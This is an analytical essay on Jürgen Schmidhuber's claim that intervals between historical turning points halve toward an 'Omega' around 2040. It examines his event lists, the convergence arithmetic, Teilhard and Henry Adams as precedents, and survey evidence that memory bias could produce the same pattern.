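# Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Omega point" argument that history converges around 2040

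## What Schmidhuber claimed and where the idea came from

In 2006 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber listed what he considered the turning points of human history and found that each interval between them was about half as long as the one before. He noted that the intervals seem to shrink to nothing around 2040, a date he called Omega (Ω). When he published the claim, he also cautioned that the pattern might come from the way people remember history or from his own wish to see Ω.

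Schmidhuber is a machine learning researcher, known to others in the field mainly for long short-term memory, a type of neural network that can learn from events far back in a sequence. He and Sepp Hochreiter published it in 1997. He became director of the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano in 1995, according to Andrian Kreye's profile *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*. The Omega point argument relates to his more theoretical work, on programs that could in principle solve any well-defined problem or rewrite themselves. The historical speculation comes at the end of papers on that subject, and it began as an answer to the practical question of how long these ideas would take to have their full effect.

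He first put the question that way in the conclusion of *The New AI* (2003), where he looked only at the history of computing. The version covering all of human history came in June 2006, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. Springer printed it the next year as a chapter of *Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, edited by Włodzisław Duch and Jacek Mańdziuk, and Schmidhuber updated it in 2012 for another collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*. A companion essay, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), appeared in *50 Years of AI*, the proceedings of a July 2006 summit at Monte Verità in Switzerland. The titles give different ages for AI because the summit counted from 1956, when John McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" came into use, while Schmidhuber counts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of proof and computation. Since 2014 he has presented a different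 list, which starts at the Big Bang and divides by four at each step.

### The computing series of 2003

Schmidhuber's series has four entries. In 1623 Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator, and Pascal and Leibniz built theirs later in the century. Roughly two centuries after Schickard, between 1834 and 1840, Charles Babbage conceived a programmable computer. Schmidhuber treats three developments from a century after that as one event: Gödel's paper of 1931, Alan Turing's reformulation of it in 1936, and the first working programmable computer, which Konrad Zuse completed in 1941. Half a century later, in 1990, Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web.

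Taking the middle year wherever Schmidhuber gives a span, the intervals come out like this:

| Event | Year | Years since the previous event | Years left to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schickard's calculator | 1623 | – | 417 |
| Babbage's programmable computer | 1837 | 214 | 203 |
| Gödel, Turing and Zuse | 1936 | 99 | 104 |
| World Wide Web | 1990 | 54 | 50 |

Each gap is roughly half the one before it (the ratios are 0.46 and 0.55). If the next gap is again half as long, about 25 years, the next radical change falls in 2015. The one after that comes 12.5 years later, in mid-2027, then another after 6.25 years, and so on. The gaps never reach zero, yet their sum is finite:

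25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 25 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 25 × 2 = 50

The sum in brackets equals 2 because each new term covers half of the remaining distance. An endless sequence of revolutions would therefore have to occur before 2040, fifty years after 1990. If the break of 2015 counts as the first, the fifteenth would come about thirteen hours after the fourteenth. In this argument, "convergence" means that the dates approach a limit, as the partial sums of a mathematical series can.

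In 2003 Schmidhuber put the limit "around 2040". In the introduction to *New Millennium AI* he widened it to between 2030 and 2040, although he used 2040 for the calculations later in the same paper. The date is less precise than the calculation makes it look. When gaps halve, the time left after any event equals the gap that has just ended, so the predicted limit depends heavily on where the last gap began. Measuring the gap before the Web from Zuse's machine of 1941 gives 49 years and a limit of 2039, while measuring it from Gödel's paper, which belongs to the same entry on the list, gives 59 years and a limit of 2049.

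A larger problem is what the list leaves out. Between 1941 and 1990, engineers replaced relays with tubes, tubes with transistors, and single transistors with chips containing many of them. Schmidhuber set these advances aside as "rather predictable, incremental progress". That judgement is defensible, but the pattern depends on it. If the transistor of 1948 counts as a breakthrough, the gaps become 99, 12 and 42 years, and none is half the one before. Schmidhuber himself also gave hardware a bigger role in AI than this judgement allows. In the 2007 essay, he credited much of the practical progress of the 1990s and 2000s to machines that had become about a thousand times faster per euro in a decade. Four events give only three gaps and two ratios to check, so a single exclusion of this kind can create or remove the pattern.

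Schmidhuber found some support in a second trend. Estimates based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate, suggested that some computers would match a human brain in raw computing power by 2015, the same year his series placed a break. Raw computing power means operations per second, regardless of what the software can do with them. By the time of Ω, he added, single machines would approach the power of all human brains combined. This second match is looser than the first, because at his rate of a thousandfold per decade, a machine equal to one brain in 2015 would not equal six billion of them until about 2048.

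### Trivial and nontrivial predictions

In the 2007 essay, Schmidhuber asked where AI research would stand in 2031, a hundred years after Gödel's paper, and sorted the possible answers into two kinds. "Trivial" predictions extend an existing trend. Computers had been getting about a thousand times faster per decade, so they would be at least a million times faster by 2031. Supercomputers of 2006 had perhaps one percent of a brain's raw power, so those of 2031 would have the power of 10,000 brains. Many tasks in pattern recognition and factory control would then become easy without basic changes to the algorithms.

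Schmidhuber also made a much bolder forecast. He wrote that theory and practical software would keep pace with hardware, and that together they would produce fairly general problem-solvers, better than most if not all humans in many fields of commercial interest. He called this prediction trivial too, because so many experts would agree with it. In his sense, a prediction is trivial if a well-informed person already expects it, however important it may be.

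"Nontrivial" predictions anticipate unexpected breakthroughs, and most people do not believe them until they come true. Schmidhuber's example was the Web, which only a few scientists and science fiction writers foresaw in 1985. They had too little influence for anyone to prepare. He compared them to the lone forecaster who, after nearly every stock market crash, turns out to have predicted it but had hardly any followers beforehand. He meant to make mostly trivial predictions, but he thought that earlier surprises might form a pattern that would reveal, if not the details of the next revolution, "at least its timing".

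The historical argument therefore falls between his two categories. Its method belongs to the trivial one, since it extends a trend, but its subject is the kind of event that by his own definition resists prediction. These are compatible, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. But insurers have a settled definition of a fire, and Schmidhuber offered no rule for deciding in advance what would count as a revolution. A forecast that gives a date without specifying the event is hard to get wrong, because almost any year has some development that a later writer could call a turning point. The stock market comparison also weakens his argument, since a forecaster who turns out right may only have been one of many guessing.

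In 2003 he had been a little more specific about what the upheaval of 2015 would involve. He was confident that the upheaval, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and something like a Gödel machine. A Gödel machine is a program that searches for mathematical proofs about its own future performance and rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will serve its goal better than searching further. The name refers to Gödel's self-referential statements. The machine's initial software includes a formal description of itself and of the hardware it runs on, so the proofs can be about the machine itself. The machine can even rewrite the part that searches for proofs, which is why Schmidhuber could imagine one improvement speeding up the next. The design's main restriction is that the machine cannot make a helpful change unless it can prove that the change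 helps. No practical implementation existed when he wrote the 2006 paper.

By 2007 Schmidhuber had moved the Gödel machine later in the sequence. His list for all of human history, the halving list, measures time in lifetimes of 80 years, and its late entries fall a quarter of a lifetime before Ω, around 2020, and an eighth of a lifetime before it, around 2030. For around 2020 he expected many computers with substantially more raw computing power than a human brain. He added the 2030 entry in 2007 and phrased it as a question: would practical variants of Gödel machines start a runaway evolution of "continually self-improving superminds", and cause more revolutions in the last decade before Ω than in all the millennia before it? The larger number of revolutions follows from the arithmetic alone, because only about a dozen entries on a halving list come before 2030 and infinitely many come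 after it. He proposed the superminds as something that could make such a pace possible, but nothing in his list of past events points to them.

In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), Schmidhuber suggested that perhaps only "human-dominated history" would end at Ω, not time itself. In his account, AIs that set their own goals would keep improving themselves up to the limits of physics and computability, and most would leave for space, where the resources are.

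### Teilhard's Omega point

The name comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who tried to combine the theory of evolution with Christian belief. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Omega Point* defines his term as the state of greatest complexity and consciousness towards which the universe must evolve. Teilhard held that matter had given rise to life, and life to thought. He expected thinking beings to then draw together into a unity, whose centre he identified with Christ.

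Teilhard attributed the human part of this process to people living on a closed surface. As their numbers and contacts grow, they press in on one another, which forces them into closer association and raises their shared consciousness. The P2P Foundation's *Teilhard de Chardin's Theory of the Omega Point* quotes him wondering what humanity would have become on a surface without limits, and one of his answers was "Perhaps even nothing at all."

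Schmidhuber wrote in 2006 that Teilhard coined the term in 1916, and he repeated the date in the printed chapter of 2007. He gave no reference for it. The biographical article *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* dates Teilhard's first essay, *La Vie cosmique* ("Cosmic Life"), to 1916, when he was serving in the First World War. In a line from that essay, quoted in *The Cosmo-Mystic*, Teilhard already calls Christ "the term of even the natural evolution of living beings", meaning the end towards which it moves. This seems to be the same idea, but the line does not contain the word Omega. It is safer to say that the idea first appeared in 1916 and that the date of the term is unsettled. Few people could have read about either then, because the Church kept Teilhard's work out of print during his lifetime. The bibliography by George A. Riggan shows that a Paris publisher brought out the wartime writings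 only in 1965. Schmidhuber did supply a reference in 2022, to an essay by Teilhard printed in 1956.

Schmidhuber kept Teilhard's picture of history heading for a single point beyond which humanity, or its successors, enters a new stage. He dropped Christ, the union of minds and the pressure of a crowded planet, and added a numerical rule and a date. He also changed the meaning of "converge". Teilhard meant that people come closer together, while Schmidhuber means that the intervals between events shrink to zero, which could happen even if people were drifting apart. The omissions matter to the argument because Teilhard at least offered a cause for the movement he described, and Schmidhuber replaced that cause with a regularity in the dates.

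In 2022 Schmidhuber explained that he preferred "Omega" to "singularity" because Teilhard had used it for the point where humanity reaches its next level, and because it sounds much better, a bit like "Oh my God". In his 2006 and 2007 texts, he had used the two terms side by side for the same date.

The term "singularity" has a separate history. Schmidhuber wrote that the idea of a historic singularity "apparently" came from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in the 1950s. Ulam was recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, and tied it to the creation of intelligence greater than human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then plotted the trend and predicted dates.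 His argument is the closest to Schmidhuber's, since he too found an exponential speed-up in lists of turning points drawn up by various historians. Their dates are also close, but refer to different things. The publisher's summary of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* puts the singularity at 2045, by which time people will connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. A slower trend would only postpone that level of ability. Schmidhuber's 2040 is the limit of a series, which exists only if the intervals keep shrinking by the same factor indefinitely.

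## The list of events and the arithmetic of convergence

The halving list goes back to the spread of modern humans from Africa, while the computing series covers only four centuries. The list measures time in 80-year lifetimes. Many people have reached that age throughout recorded history, although high child mortality kept the average lifespan much lower. Schmidhuber took the events from the subjects of the major chapters in history books.

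The table gives the slightly longer version that Schmidhuber published in 2007, with the calendar dates that follow if Ω is 2040. The last two entries were still in the future when he wrote.

| Lifetimes before Ω | Years before Ω | Date | Main events named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40,960 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans start colonizing the world from Africa |
| 256 | 20,480 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
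| 128 | 10,240 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, first permanent settlements |
| 64 | 5,120 | 3100 BC | Civilizations of Sumer and Egypt, writing |
| 32 | 2,560 | 520 BC | Greek democracy, science and art; Old Testament; major Asian religions; the zero in India |
| 16 | 1,280 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science and culture |
| 8 | 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Chinese and European voyages, Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation, start of the Scientific Revolution |
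| 4 | 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first flying machines, first steam engines |
| 2 | 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory, theory of evolution, height of European colonialism |
| 1 | 80 | 1960 | Nuclear stalemate, peak of the population explosion, first spacecraft and commercial computers, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 40 | 2000 | End of the Cold War, personal computers, World Wide Web, mathematical theory of universal AI |
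| 1/4 | 20 | 2020 | Many computers with more raw computing power than a brain |
| 1/8 | 10 | 2030 | Possible runaway self-improvement by Gödel machines |

### How much room the error bar leaves

Schmidhuber asked readers to attach an error of "not much more than 10 percent" to each date. He did not say what it is a percentage of, but the only sensible reading is the time between the event and Ω. On that reading, the date for agriculture may be about 1,000 years too early or too late, the 1400 date may be off by 64 years, and the 1960 date by eight.

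These margins are wide for a list with so many entries. Of the 320 years between 1400 and 1720, 96 lie within the margin of one entry or the other. The share is the same in all the other intervals, so an event picked at random has about a 30 percent chance of fitting the list. If a writer can choose among four equally famous events, the chance that at least one fits is about 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴).

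From 520 BC onwards, every past entry names several events, some of them centuries apart. The entry for 1400 runs from the Mongol Empire, which Genghis Khan founded in 1206, to the Reformation of 1517 and the Scientific Revolution after it. The margin covers only 1336 to 1464, which includes Western printing but none of those three. The Indian zero is even further from its entry's date. Theodore Modis, who compiled his own milestone list, dates it to about AD 560, more than a thousand years later.

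In the entry for 2000, by contrast, the best-known events come too early. The Web dates from 1990 and the Cold War ended by 1991, about 50 years before Ω instead of 40. The theory of universal AI, which Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s on a grant held by Schmidhuber, does fit the date. But Schmidhuber himself asked whether anyone would later consider it a milestone.

He also changed some entries between versions without moving their dates. The 2006 entry for 1720 included the start of the Industrial Revolution. In the 2007 version, the first steam engines only "prepare" it, which is easier to defend because most historians put the start several decades after 1720.

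### Why the series converges

As in the computing series, the remaining gaps on the halving list always add up to the time left. After an event T years before Ω, the gaps are T/2, T/4, T/8 and so on, which add up to T. If each entry is instead a quarter as far from Ω as the last, the gaps are 3T/4, 3T/16 and so on, which also add up to T. Any fixed fraction below one gives the same result, because the dates are counted back from Ω. The convergence itself is therefore no evidence about history. The evidence has to come from how well real events match the dates, and from whether dates counted back from another Ω would match them equally well.

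The pace of events follows from the same gaps. With T years to go, the next event is T/2 years away, which makes the pace one event per T/2 years. If t is the current date, this is

2 / (Ω − t) events per year.

On the halving list, the pace was one turning point in 320 years in 1400, one in 160 years in 1720, and one in 80 years in 1880. This growth is hyperbolic over calendar time. The pace took 320 years to double after 1400 but only 160 years to double again, and the doubling time keeps shrinking until the pace becomes infinite at Ω. If the pace grew exponentially, it would double in a fixed time, such as every century, and would be finite at every date. Schmidhuber calls the pattern exponential, which is correct if one counts by event, since each gap is half the previous one.

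The formula places infinitely many entries between 2030 and Ω, and only 28 halvings after the 2030 entry, the list is about one second from Ω. Long before that, the entries would come faster than anyone could notice or record a historical event, so the formula must stop describing history at some point before Ω, even if it has been right until then.

Kurzweil also called his curve exponential, and Korotayev (2018) corrected him in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Korotayev fitted a hyperbolic formula to the list of milestones by Modis that Kurzweil had used and to another by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The formula is C/(t* − t), where t* is the date of the singularity and C is a constant. The best fit for Modis's list gave a t* of 2029 and a C of about 2.1, and the best fit for Panov's gave a t* of 2027 and a C of about 1.9. If each interval between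 milestones were exactly half the one before, C would be 2.

Modis's and Panov's lists are probably the best support for Schmidhuber's halving. The two men worked independently and used no common sources, and according to Korotayev the origin of life is the only milestone with roughly the same name and date on both lists. So the pattern probably doesn't come only from Schmidhuber's choice of events. It could still come from a bias that all three men share, such as a better memory for recent events.

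The closeness of the fit is less impressive. Korotayev's formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in pace on each list, but almost any long list of milestones would show a strong correlation. The time to the next event is always part of the time left to the singularity, so the gaps have to shrink as the time left falls from billions of years to decades.

### The quartering list

In his January 2012 talk *When creative machines overtake man*, Schmidhuber (2012) started 40,000 years before Ω and divided the remaining time by four at each step. This removed every second entry from the halving list: bow and arrow, writing, Chinese printing, the Enlightenment and the 1960s. Since 2014 he has presented a version that also divides by four but starts at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. The dates below are his rounded figures from 2022.

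| Years before Ω | Event |
|---|---|
| 13.8 billion | Big Bang |
| 3.5 billion | Life on Earth |
| 900 million | Animal-like, mobile life |
| 220 million | Mammals |
| 55 million | First primates |
| 13 million | First hominids |
| 3.5 million | First stone tools |
| 800,000 | Controlled fire |
| 200,000 | Anatomically modern humans |
| 50,000 | Behaviourally modern humans start colonizing the world |
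| 13,000 | Agriculture, domestic animals, first settlements |
| 3,300 | First population explosion, in the Iron Age |
| 800 | Guns, cannons and rockets in China |
| 200 | Industrial Revolution, telephone, germ theory, second population explosion |
| 50 | End of the Cold War, cheap computers, mobile phones, the Web |
| 13 | Cheap AIs with the power of a human brain (forecast) |

This list is in one respect stricter than the halving list, whose dates all depended on the choice of an 80-year lifetime as the unit. Here the dates depend on the measured age of the universe, so Schmidhuber could not adjust them once he had settled on the Big Bang, a ratio of four and an Ω of 2040. The entries are also twice as far apart on a logarithmic scale, which halves the chance that a random event fits. Schmidhuber put most of the errors below 10 percent.

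Schmidhuber could still choose the events and, to some extent, their dates. Modis dates the first stone tools to 2.2 million years ago, Panov to between 1.6 and 2 million, and Schmidhuber to 3.5 million. Modis dates controlled fire to 325,000 years ago, Panov to between 600,000 and 700,000, and Schmidhuber to 800,000. The date for "first hominids" ranges from 4.4 million years ago on Panov's list to 28.5 million on Modis's, because the compilers mean different animals by the term. Some of these differences come from newer finds and others from definitions, but all are much larger than 10 percent.

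Schmidhuber wrote that he did not know why dividing by four kept matching defining moments. He said he had also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, but "only quarters seem to work".

This remark affects how strong the fit is as evidence. If a ratio with no historical basis has a 5 percent chance of producing an impressive list by luck, someone who tries four such ratios has a 19 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). The 5 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure, but a fit found by searching is always weaker evidence than the same fit predicted in advance. The starting point, the value of Ω and the events could also be varied, and each of these multiplies the number of possible lists.

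Schmidhuber was fair, though, to report the ratios that failed, and their failure counts somewhat in his favour, because if he had been completely free to pick events, he could have made thirds and fifths work too.

The lists by Modis and Panov allow a rough check, since neither man was looking for quarters. From the origin of life to agriculture, the quartering list has ten dates. Without rounding, four of them come within 10 percent of a milestone on at least one of the two lists: those at about 216 million, 54 million, 211,000 and (barely) 13,200 years. Halving would add nine more dates in between, where the quartering list has no entries. Five of those nine have a match:

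- 431 million years, when plants were colonizing land
- 27 million years, close to Modis's first hominids
- 1.7 million years, within Panov's range for the first stone tools
- 421,000 years, close to Panov's date for standardized stone tools
- 105,000 years, close to Modis's earliest burials

With so few dates, five out of nine is not meaningfully better than four out of ten. But if quarters had a special place in history, they should have done clearly better than the points between them, and on these two lists they did not.

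### The two lists compared

The two lists both end at 2040 but have no dates in common, even though dividing by four is the same as halving twice. Agriculture falls 10,240 years before Ω on the halving list and about 13,200 years before it on the quartering list. For the spread of modern humans, the figures are about 41,000 and 52,600. The quartering figure is about 28 percent larger in both cases, and in all the later pairs, such as 640 and 823 years or 40 and 51. This is because the quartering list is equivalent to a halving list with a lifetime of 103 years and every second entry missing.

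Errors of 10 percent are too small to close this gap. With that margin, agriculture began at most 11,264 years before Ω on the halving list and at least 11,845 years before it on the quartering list. The two ranges meet only if the error reaches 12.5 percent. "Not much more than 10 percent" might include 12.5 percent, but then the true date would have to lie at the edge of both ranges, as would the date of every other event the lists share. Modis's date for agriculture, 11,000 years ago, falls within the halving list's range but not the quartering list's.

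Schmidhuber found events to fit two different sets of dates. In the 2012 talk, he said that agriculture came "precisely" 10,000 years before Ω. He used the same word for the next two steps, which were the Axial Age, when the major religions and Greek philosophy arose, at 2,500 years, and then the Renaissance. When he started from the Big Bang instead, every date moved back by about 28 percent, and he again found an event for each one. Agriculture moved to 13,000 years. An Iron Age population explosion replaced the Axial Age, and Chinese guns, which had shared an entry with the Renaissance in 2007, replaced the Renaissance at 800 years. Germ theory went from 160 years to 200, and the Web from 40 to 50. Both sets used the same ratio and Ω, and both seemed to fit history closely, so it is evidently not hard to find a suitable event near a given date.

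### Moving Ω

There is weak evidence that Schmidhuber has sometimes used a later Ω. *#ThinkAbout 2*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, summarizes a talk he gave in German and puts Ω at 2050, with essentially the same quartering list. The later date may be a misunderstanding, since the writer says they are not a scientist and gives the range 2030 to 2050 in the title. Schmidhuber's own essays and the transcript of the 2012 talk give about 2040. A ten-year difference would not visibly change most of the list.

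Even a change of 40 years is hard to detect. If Ω is 2080 and the lifetime stays at 80 years, equally famous events are available for the new dates:

| Years before Ω | Date if Ω = 2040 | Date if Ω = 2080 | Events near the new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1960 | 2000 | The Web, cheap computers, first draft of the human genome |
| 160 | 1880 | 1920 | Mass-produced cars, radio broadcasting, artificial fertilizer, quantum physics |
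| 320 | 1720 | 1760 | Enlightenment, start of the Industrial Revolution |
| 640 | 1400 | 1440 | Western printing, Renaissance |
| 1,280 | AD 760 | AD 800 | Charlemagne's empire, Baghdad as a centre of science |
| 2,560 | 520 BC | 480 BC | Greek victory over Persia, rise of classical Athens, Confucius |

Some events fit better with an Ω of 2080 than with 2040. Schmidhuber dates Western printing to around 1444, which is 7 percent away from the old entry and less than 1 percent from the new one. Columbus's voyage of 1492 was outside the 10 percent margin and is now inside it. Modis puts the Industrial Revolution at about 1775, which is 17 percent away from the old entry and 5 percent from the new one. DNA, the first spacecraft and the first commercial computers fit less well, because they now fall between two entries.

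The list is this flexible because the margin grows with an event's age. If an event T years before Ω may be off by 10 percent, it can fix Ω only to within about T/10 years. Agriculture fixes it to within a thousand years, writing to within 500, and the entry for 1400 to within 64. A 40-year shift in Ω therefore falls within the margin for any event more than 400 years before it, or before 1640. Of the eleven entries that were in the past when Schmidhuber wrote, only those for 1720, 1880, 1960 and 2000 can distinguish 2040 from 2080. On the quartering list, only two of the fifteen past entries can, those 200 and 50 years before Ω. The older entries contain almost no information about when the list ends, although they make it look better supported.

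The most recent entries constrain Ω most tightly, to within eight years for 1960 and four for 2000, but they are also the hardest to choose well. Schmidhuber himself warned in the 2007 essay that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its significance. He labelled the entry for 2000 "now" and placed it half a lifetime before Ω. If the computers and networks of that time belong a full lifetime before Ω instead, Ω moves to 2080, and no event before 1640 can rule that out.

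## Whether the speed-up lies in history or in memory

Schmidhuber gave two reasons to distrust his own list. The first is that he might find patterns that suit his wishes and ignore others. He admitted in 2006 that he was very interested in witnessing Ω and that, born in 1963, he should not expect to live long past 2040, when he will turn 77. The second is that people may remember, and record in history books, fewer events per century the further back they look, which would make any list of milestones seem to accelerate. He discussed this memory explanation at some length in 2006 and raised it again in the abstract of the updated chapter (Schmidhuber 2012).

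Schmidhuber's personal motive would matter most where he had a free choice, such as in selecting the events and in setting Ω, which he assumed to be 2040 and did not calculate from the list. But his wishes cannot explain other people's lists, and wanting to see a date does not make it wrong. If compilers choose dates they hope to see, a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old working in the same year should arrive at different dates, whereas if the cause is the way societies remember, their dates should be much the same.

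### Equal space for each doubling

Schmidhuber proposed that memory gives equal space to intervals that double in length going back in time. For example, the years between two and four lifetimes ago get as much space as the years between four and eight lifetimes ago. Only a few events from each interval are remembered.

Suppose that an important event happens every ten years, with no speeding up at all, and that a historian keeps one event from each interval:

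| Years ago | Important events | Events kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–80 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 80–160 | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| 160–320 | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| 320–640 | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| 640–1,280 | 64 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 1,280–2,560 | 128 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 2,560–5,120 | 256 | 1 | 0.4% |

If each remembered event comes from the middle of its interval, the events are 3,840, 1,920, 960, 480, 240, 120 and 60 years old. Each gap is half the one before, even though history itself did not accelerate. If the historian keeps k events per interval, the number of remembered events per year at an age of a years is k/(a ln 2), which is inversely proportional to age.

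A more damaging consequence of the rule is that a list made with it would carry no information about the pace of history. The rule fixes the number of events kept from each interval, so the list shows the same pattern whether the real pace was constant, rising or falling, as long as every interval contains something worth keeping.

Schmidhuber also mentioned a form of decay he called similar, in which all events older than n units of time share an amount of memory proportional to 1/n. This decay is steeper, because each interval gets half as much space as the next more recent one, and remembered events per year fall as 1/a². A list of events remembered this way would also accelerate, but its gaps would not shrink by a constant factor, so only the equal-space rule produces a halving list.

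### The historian of 1525 and Henry Adams

Schmidhuber imagined a historian writing in 1525. Western printing had begun around 1444, Europeans had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had followed after another 24 years (it began in 1517, so this is one year off). If the gaps kept halving, the next ones would be 12, 6, 3 and so on, adding up to 24 years, and history would have converged in 1540. Doubling the 48-year gap and counting back from 1444 also leads to 1348, when the Black Death was spreading through Europe.

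In Schmidhuber's list, printing, the European voyages and the Reformation share a single entry, for 1400. Three breakthroughs that could have looked like an accelerating series in 1525 had merged into one by 2006, as the memory explanation requires. However, Schmidhuber named no historian who had predicted a convergence from these events, and he chose them with hindsight. He noted that people in 1525 would have included other events that are now mostly forgotten.

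The American historian Henry Adams is a real example. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dated 1 January 1909, appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams took from physical chemistry the idea that a substance can change phase abruptly, as when water turns to steam, and applied it to human thought. He based his rule on the break between religious and scientific thinking, which he placed around 1600. He wrote that no one had ever doubted this break. He believed that society had accelerated enormously since then, and that by any physical measure its power was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800.

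To get dates, Adams assumed that the average speed of each phase is the square of the speed before it. The length of each phase in years is then the square root of the previous length:

| Phase | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, or about 17.5 years | 1917 |
| Ethereal | √17.5, or about 4 years | 1921 |

The last phase would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities". Adams thought a very long standstill might follow or, if people gained control of cosmic forces, a change as surprising as water turning to vapour.

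Adams's arithmetic is much weaker than Schmidhuber's. The square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so applying the rule in months ends the Electric Phase in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. The series also does not converge, because repeated square roots approach one and would produce endless further phases of slightly more than a year each. Adams avoided this by stopping at the fourth phase.

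The essay is, however, a close precedent for the expectation. Adams, a historian, used different milestones and a different rule, and concluded that tens of thousands of years of acceleration would reach their limit twelve years after he was writing. He also considered letting the Mechanical Phase run for another hundred years, which moves the limit to about 2025. He called the effect on the last term negligible. The length of the last phase barely changes, but the end date moves by more than a century because it depends almost entirely on when the Mechanical Phase ends. Adams's first choice for that date was his own time.

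### A date that moves with the compiler

Separating the two explanations would require lists compiled in different periods. If history accelerates towards a fixed date, a careful historian in 1906 should already have found that date. Using the milestones Schmidhuber lists around 1400, 1720 and 1880, that historian would have seen the gaps halving from 320 to 160 years and put Ω in 2040. If memory produces the pattern, the date should stay about the same distance ahead of whoever compiles the list.

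Taken strictly, the equal-space rule puts the limit in the compiler's own year, because the intervals shrink towards the present. Schmidhuber's Ω was 34 years ahead of him, which seems to favour real acceleration. But the rule cannot hold strictly for recent events. It would give the week before last as much space as the whole period from 1,280 to 2,560 years ago, and historians usually wait some time before they call anything a turning point. It is more plausible that the space levels off over the last few decades, so that remembered events per year fall as 1/(a + b), where b is a fixed number of years. In a list compiled in year P, an event of year t has the age P − t, and the number of remembered events per year is proportional to

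1 / (P + b − t).

The pace on a halving list has the same form, 2/(Ω − t), with Ω in place of P + b. If P is 2006 and b is 34, the memory explanation predicts convergence in 2040, as real acceleration does. A single list therefore can't be used to tell the two explanations apart, however well it fits. That would take lists made in other years, because under the memory explanation a similar list from 1906 would converge in 1940 and one from 2106 in 2140.

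Schmidhuber's use of 2040 ever since 2003 does not help settle whether the speed-up lies in history or in memory, because he supplied the date himself each time. Other people's dates are mixed evidence. Adams's date of 1921 was close to his own time, as expected if the speed-up lies in memory. But in 1983 the astronomer Gerald Hawkins derived a limit of 2053 from a series of changes in how people saw the universe. That is 13 years later than Schmidhuber's limit, although Hawkins published 23 years before him. The three men used different events and rules, so the comparison is weak. A better test would apply one rule to the chapter headings of world histories from 1800, 1900 and 2000.

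### How collective memory thins

Surveys give some direct evidence of the bias. *Social representations of history, wars and politics* (Techio, Bobowik and colleagues, 2010) summarizes a 2006 study in which Pennebaker and colleagues asked people to name the most important events of the last 1,000, 100 and 10 years. If people chose events evenly across each period, about one in ten would fall in its latest tenth. The table compares the answers with what real acceleration would produce if memory were perfect, the halving list were exact and the survey took place around 2000.

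| Period | Latest tenth | Events named from the latest tenth | Expected from real acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | Last century | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 years | Last decade | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 10 years | Last year | At least 4 | 1 of 10 |

A real speed-up in history could explain the answers for the millennium but not those for the decade. With 40 years left to Ω, the pace hardly changes within ten years, yet people still favoured the latest year. A memory rule based on ratios of ages, such as the equal-space rule, should give a similar share at every scale. The surveys found roughly this, though the numbers are small.

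The bias is particularly strong for the last hundred years. For *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009), Liu, Paez and colleagues asked about 1,600 students in 12 countries between 2003 and 2006 which seven events they would teach as the most important in world history. On average, 72 percent of the answers came from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and 7 percent from the nineteenth. The nineteenth century was then roughly 100 to 200 years old, so it spans one doubling of age. If every doubling got 7 percent, it would take ten more doublings to account for the 72 percent, and the most recent would fall only weeks before the survey. But many of the answers were the two world wars, so the drop at about a century is far steeper than the equal-space rule allows.

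The rule may still hold for older events. At 7 percent per doubling, the remaining 21 percent of the answers would reach back to about the fourth century AD, and almost nothing older made any country's top ten. Students in India and China, despite the age of their civilizations, put only three events from before the twentieth century on their two lists combined.

A likely reason for the break is that people pass on recent history by talking about it. Techio and colleagues note that family memories of dramatic events usually go back no further than the grandparents. Older events survive mainly in books and other records. In East Timor, where violence had repeatedly interrupted the students' schooling, 96 percent of their answers concerned the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Liu and colleagues attribute this more to word of mouth and the mass media than to formal education.

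Their survey also allows a rough version of the test that compares lists from different times. In an earlier round, with data from the 1990s and 12 other countries, the French and Industrial Revolutions each appeared in eight of the top-ten lists. In the new round the French Revolution appeared in three and the Industrial Revolution in six, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 appeared in nine and the Iraq War in eight. The change of countries may explain some of this, but events only a few years old had clearly displaced much older ones.

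The preference for recent events also depends on how researchers ask the question. When Techio and colleagues gave 1,179 students in seven countries a fixed list of events to rate, the preference appeared only partly. The students rated the Second World War above other twentieth-century wars and revolutions, but did not consider wars and political events more important than the Industrial Revolution. Part of the bias in open surveys therefore comes from which events people think of first. This should affect Schmidhuber less than a student answering an open survey, because he worked from the chapters of history books.

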